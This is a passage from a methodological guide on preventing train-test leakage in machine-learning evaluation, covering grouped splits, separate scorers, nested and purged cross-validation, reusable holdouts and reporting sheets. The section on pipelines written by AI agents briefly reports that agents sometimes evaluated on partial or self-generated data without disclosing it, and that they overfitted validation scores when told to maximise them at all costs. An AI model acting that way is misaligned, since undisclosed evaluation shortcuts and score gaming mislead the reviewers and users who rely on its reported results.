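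Combining two kinds of link can cause the same problem even if each kind is harmless alone. Zheng and Xu (2026) measured this in six collections of instructions in *A Symmetric Layer-Union Audit of Component Collapse in Hierarchical Procedural Corpora*. In Doc2Dial, a collection of government-service documents, the largest component held 1.3 per cent of the passages when they linked only similar text, 1.6 per cent when they linked only passages from the same document, and 98.8 per cent when they used both kinds of link. Keeping that last component whole in training would leave about 380 of the 31,602 passages for testing. In a collection of repair guides, the share rose from under 0.2 per cent to 42 per cent, but in the other four collections it stayed below 14 per cent. Component sizes are therefore worth computing before choosing a rule.

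Another option is to drop test items instead of grouping them. *PhreshPhish* (2025), a collection of phishing websites, removed every test site that was too similar to a training site, because sites from the same phishing kit could not be identified. *GraphInfer-Bench* (2026) removed duplicates before splitting at random, which eliminated 4.0 per cent of the samples. Fast approximate searches miss some links between similar items. After *Refnd* separated protein fragments by similarity, a few test sequences still exceeded its limit of 50 per cent identity with a training sequence. The overlap audit should therefore also run on the finished split.

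### Split first, then fit

Every step that learns from data comes after the split and learns only from the training part. To standardise a column, for example, the program computes the mean and standard deviation of the training rows and uses them to standardise both the training and test rows. In cross-validation, it recomputes them for every round.

Keeping test data out of steps that don't use labels often has only a small benefit. Dubey (2024), in *Evaluating the fairness of task-adaptive pretraining on unlabeled test data*, trained language models further on unlabelled text before 25 classification tasks, taking the text either from the test items or from an independent sample. The extra training raised the average accuracy of BERT and GPT-2 by 2 to 6 percentage points, but the choice of text made less than half a point of difference. The rule is still worth keeping because it takes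 almost no effort, and without it the evaluator would have to show that each exception is harmless.

Under the same rule, Meiklejohn treats any file computed from test data as test data, including files of scaling constants, rankings and thresholds. After two faults, one of them a leak, the project deleted 1,120 derived files. An earlier integrity check had passed because it compared a recorded value with one recomputed from a cached file, and both came from the same contaminated computation.

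### A separate scorer

The safest way to keep labels out of the predictor is to store them where it can't read them:

1. An export script writes only the fields on an allow-list, plus a random number for each row.
2. The predictor reads this file and writes one prediction per number.
3. The script hashes the predictions, so that a later change would show.
4. A separate program, the only one with access to the labels, matches predictions to labels and computes the score.

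An allow-list of fields is safer than a list of forbidden ones, because a new column stays out until somebody permits it. A random number replaces the original identifier, because the original can reveal the label. A predictor built this way passes the label-swap test, provided nobody uses the scores to change the predictor.

*Beyond Plausible Prediction* (Hu, Cristea and colleagues, 2026) lists what the model is and isn't shown in SafeWebWorld, a benchmark on whether a web agent should carry out an action, ask first or refuse. The model receives the user's goal, the security policy, the page content and the proposed action. It doesn't receive the expected decision, the type of risk, the source or the record's identifier. The scorer counts malformed replies in the total, so a model can't improve its score by failing to answer hard items.

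The permitted text can still reveal part of the label. Hu and colleagues found that single words and the template behind a scenario helped predict the right decision.

### Choosing in nested loops

All choices of layer, threshold or hyperparameter belong on validation data. When there is too little data for a separate validation set, nested cross-validation makes the choices inside each round. An outer loop sets one part of the data aside. An inner loop cross-validates all the candidates on the rest and picks one, and the program trains it on all of the rest and scores it once on the part it had set aside. If D is the dataset and Dₖ the part set aside in round k of K, the result is

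score = (1/K) Σₖ score of h_ĵ₍ₖ₎ on Dₖ, where ĵ₍ₖ₎ depends only on D without Dₖ.

The software package *bioLeak* includes an example in which a model predicts an outcome from three columns of random noise. Tuning in the inner loops gave penalties of 0.928, 0.838 and 0.003 across three outer rounds, and the mean AUROC was 0.45, close to chance. This variation in penalties is acceptable because the score describes the whole procedure, including how the penalty is chosen, rather than one setting.

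*A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* (Roth, 2026) describes software that enforces the rule of testing only once. Users can score a model on validation data as often as they like, but the separate command for scoring it on test data fails if called again on the same data. In a companion study, repeated use of the test set added about 0.04 to AUROC, compared with at most 0.005 for preparing the data before the split. Roth notes that the check doesn't detect when a user splits the data again in a new session or alters columns before the split.

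### Freezing the split

The evaluator then writes each record's identifier and its side of the split to a file in a fixed order and publishes the file's hash, so anyone can later check that the split hasn't changed. The hash doesn't show that the split was clean, but an overlap table gives some evidence of that. Hu and colleagues publish this one for their 30,000 training, 1,000 validation and 3,000 test records.

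| Pair | Identical records | Semantic duplicates | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and validation | 0 | 0 | Pass |
| Training and test | 0 | 0 | Pass |
| Validation and test | 0 | 0 | Pass |
| Test and a fixed sample of 300 | 300 | 300 | Declared subset |

The last row shows that this overlap is intended. The table would be more useful if it also listed the method for finding semantic duplicates, its threshold and the share of known duplicates it detects.

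The evaluator has to rerun the audit whenever somebody adds data. Suppose a seventh record, G, nearly matches C and shares a source with D. G then links component 1 in training with component 2 in the test set. Leaving G out restores the old boundary. But if G shows that C and D came from the same person, the old split was already faulty, and the evaluator has to correct it and publish a new version.

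### Data with an order in time

In data such as prices, a record's label often depends on later records, so neighbouring rows overlap even if no two are identical. Purged cross-validation, which Marcos López de Prado developed in 2017 for financial data, removes training rows whose labels overlap in time with the test rows or their labels. An embargo also removes some training rows after the test period, because events during that period may still affect them.

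Suppose a dataset covers 20 days, each day's label depends on the next two days, and days 9 to 12 are the test set. The labels of days 7 and 8 use test days 9 and 10, and the labels of test days 11 and 12 use days 13 and 14. Purging therefore removes days 7, 8, 13 and 14 from training, and a 5 per cent embargo (one day) also removes day 15. This leaves 11 of the 16 days outside the test set for training.

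The model still learns from days 16 to 20, which come after the test. Purging is therefore enough to support a claim about how well a pattern holds across the whole period, but a claim about forecasting needs training data that end before the test begins. *Report2Alpha-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on investment research, shows them data from only the earlier period. Each agent's candidate trading signals performed similarly in that period, and clear differences appeared only in the later period.

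### What each control was worth in one case

The *bioLeak* paper tests several of these rules on gene activity in 2,015 ovarian cancer samples from 14 studies. The task is to predict three-year survival. Each row of the table changes one thing from the row above.

| Split | Selection of genes | Leaking columns | AUROC | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole studies held out | 100 genes, chosen in each training part | No | 0.610 | |
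| Whole studies held out | None | No | 0.682 | +0.072 |
| Random rows held out | None | No | 0.717 | +0.035 |
| Random rows held out | None | Yes | 0.810 | +0.093 |

The leaking columns account for 0.093 of the total gap of 0.200, or 47 per cent. The first step accounts for another 36 per cent, but that is because picking 100 genes was a worse method than letting the model use all 2,000, not because of a leak. Excluding that step, the leaking columns make up 73 per cent of the gap. The random split inflates the result only if the claim is about patients in a new study.

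These shares also depend on the order of the steps and on how strong the leaks were. The author added the leaking columns on purpose, and one was the outcome plus random noise. Less noise would have given a larger share.

Holding out whole studies still left 21,435 pairs of nearly identical samples split between training and test. These pairs must span different studies, so the paper's argument that they can't inflate the score because copies within a study stay together doesn't apply to them. Some may be false matches, since any two samples tend to have similar gene activity. Linking the pairs into components and rerunning the analysis with each component kept on one side of the split would show whether they inflate the score.

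### Using a test set more than once

In practice, researchers use the same benchmark for years. The reusable holdout of Dwork and colleagues, described in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), limits what each use reveals. Researchers query the test data only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. For each query, such as a model's accuracy, Thresholdout computes the answer on both the training and the test data. If the two values differ by less than a threshold T plus random noise, it returns the training value. Otherwise it returns the test value plus noise and deducts one from a budget B.

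With T = 0.04, a model with an accuracy of 0.81 in training and 0.79 in the test gets the answer 0.81. A model with 0.93 and 0.78 gets roughly 0.78, which tells the researcher that it has overfitted. The guarantee comes from differential privacy, a way of limiting how much any single record can affect an output. For n test records and noise of scale σ, changing one record multiplies the probability of any series of answers by at most e^ε, where

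ε = 2B/(σn).

With B = 10, σ = 0.01 and n = 10,000, ε is 0.2 and the factor is 1.22, so the researcher can adapt very little to particular items.

The proven accuracy is much lower. Under a bound in *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019), all the answers are within τ of the truth with probability 1 − β, but τ is never smaller than T/√β. For T = 0.04 and 95 per cent confidence, τ is at least about 18 percentage points, though actual errors may be far smaller.

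Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tried a simpler limit, in which an AI agent developing models learned only whether each one beat the best so far. It did as well as or better than agents that saw the full score. Because the agent sees so little, researchers can count every possible history of feedback and calculate an interval that allows for all of them. With 5,000 validation items and up to 50 attempts, the interval is ±2.4 percentage points for the first model and ±4.7 for the seventh improvement.

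Ordinary reuse did little damage in the experiments. When agents had access to the validation data and were told to maximise the validation score at all costs, that score was more than 10 per cent better than the score on untouched data at 38 of 102 checkpoints. The distortion from reuse therefore depends heavily on what the researcher can see and is trying to achieve.

A private test set limits access further because outsiders can use it only by submitting a model or its predictions, but this also means they can't audit it. Publishing hashes of the normalised items would at least let developers search their training data for exact copies, though anyone could use the hashes to confirm a guess at a short item.

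Newly written items avoid old leaks but may differ in difficulty, as the new CIFAR-10 images did. Running older models on both the old and new items helps show how much of a change in score comes from the items. Meiklejohn uses each new concert as a fresh test. Once the result has influenced the recogniser, that concert counts as development data for all later versions, though the recording can still serve as a test for an unrelated question.

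### Pipelines written by AI agents

AI agents now write many evaluation pipelines, and they can repeat the mistakes in the code they learned from. *SemPipes* (2026), which looked at only a few examples, found agent-written programs that joined the training and test data and prepared them together, as is common in contest code. In *ML2B* (2025), where agents had to write training and prediction as separate functions, an automatic code check found a possible leak in about 4 per cent of 2,520 programs. The two results don't measure the same thing, but they suggest that setting the program's structure in advance helps.

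Such checks don't show whether the split uses the right unit. Meiklejohn warns that an agent can build a formally valid split on the wrong unit, and that so much work can follow that nobody looks at the unit again. Having a different agent rerun the evaluation doesn't help if that agent uses the same split.

Agents may also fail to report which data they evaluated on. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) reports that two systems that carry out and write up research sometimes evaluated on part of a benchmark or on data they had generated, and did not always say so in the paper. A reviewer therefore needs the code and logs as well as the paper.

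In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), agents stopped memorising the data outright once they were told in their instructions that a held-out split existed. It is still safer to put the test data and the scorer where the agent can't access them, as Bertran and colleagues did with their validation data.

### What a clean boundary costs

Losing some test items widens the confidence interval slightly. At 80 per cent accuracy, the 95 per cent interval is ±2.5 points with 1,000 independent items and ±2.8 with 770.

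Grouping shows that there was less independent evidence than the number of rows suggested. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider's test part has 200 episodes of 100 frames, or 20,000 frames. If the errors on two frames of the same episode have a correlation ρ, the frames are worth about

20,000 / (1 + 99ρ)

independent ones. For ρ = 0.5 that is 396, so the interval is about seven times as wide as for 20,000 independent frames. The narrower interval would have been wrong under either split.

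A change in the test population is harder to correct. Araz and colleagues removed the songs that reuse several others, so their test provides little information about such songs. *PhreshPhish* drops sites that resemble known ones, so it measures how well a filter detects unfamiliar phishing sites, although a filter in use also encounters many familiar ones. Authors should describe the dropped items and, if possible, report a separate score on them.

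### Repairing a published result

Some leaks can be fixed just by moving code. *LeakageDetector 2.0* (2025), a tool for programmers, can move the train-test split ahead of the steps that prepare the data. If somebody has already used the test set to make choices, editing the code can't undo that, and the usual remedy is a new test set.

When test inputs also appear in the training data, it is best to remove the copies from the training data, retrain, and score the original and retrained models on the same test items. In the invented example below, 200 of 1,000 test items had copies in the training data.

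| Model | 200 repeated items | 800 other items | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 95% | 70% | 75.0% |
| Retrained without the copies | 80% | 69% | 71.2% |

The corrected score is 3.8 points lower. Deleting the repeated items from the test instead would have lowered the score by 5 points, to 70 per cent, partly because those items are easier. The one-point loss on the other items probably comes from having less training data, and difference-in-differences retraining can separate that effect from the effect of the leak. If nobody can retrain the model, the authors can still report its old score on all the items and on the unrepeated ones.

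For cross-validation, *bioLeak* compares the two procedures on the same folds and gives no p-value or interval if the folds differ. In a related comparison on the ovarian data, 20 repeats gave an average inflation of 0.180, with an interval from 0.172 to 0.186. The interval is narrow because every repeat uses the same samples, so it gives little indication of the inflation in other patients.

Correcting leakage can overturn a paper's main finding. Princeton University's page on leakage describes four papers that had found complex models better than logistic regression at predicting civil war. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the leaks, the complex models did not do substantially better in any of them. Nobody could have found these errors by reading the papers. Kapoor and Narayanan propose a reporting form, the model info sheet, which would have revealed each error because authors must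 use it to argue that training and test data are separate, that every input is legitimate and that the test data match the claim.

The following entries, for an invented velocity probe, would let another researcher check those arguments.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model's state contains velocity, in episodes new to the probe |
| Group | Episode |
| Links and components | Same episode or same starting position; 1,000 episodes in 990 components |
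| Split | 80/20 by component, with the hash of the file |
| Fitted steps | Scaling, on training episodes only |
| Permitted inputs | The model's state at one time step |
| Choices | Layer and probe size, by cross-validation within the training episodes |
| Uses of the test set | One |
| Overlap found | No identical frames; 12 near-duplicates, with the method and threshold |
| Items dropped | The 12 near-duplicates, all from episodes in which nothing moved |
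| Overlap with the world model's own training data | Unknown |

An author can fill in such a sheet wrongly, and others can check it only if they can run the code on the data. The sheet should allow "unknown" as an entry, as Swelam and colleagues did when they classified the UCR datasets, because readers can easily mistake a blank for a clean result.
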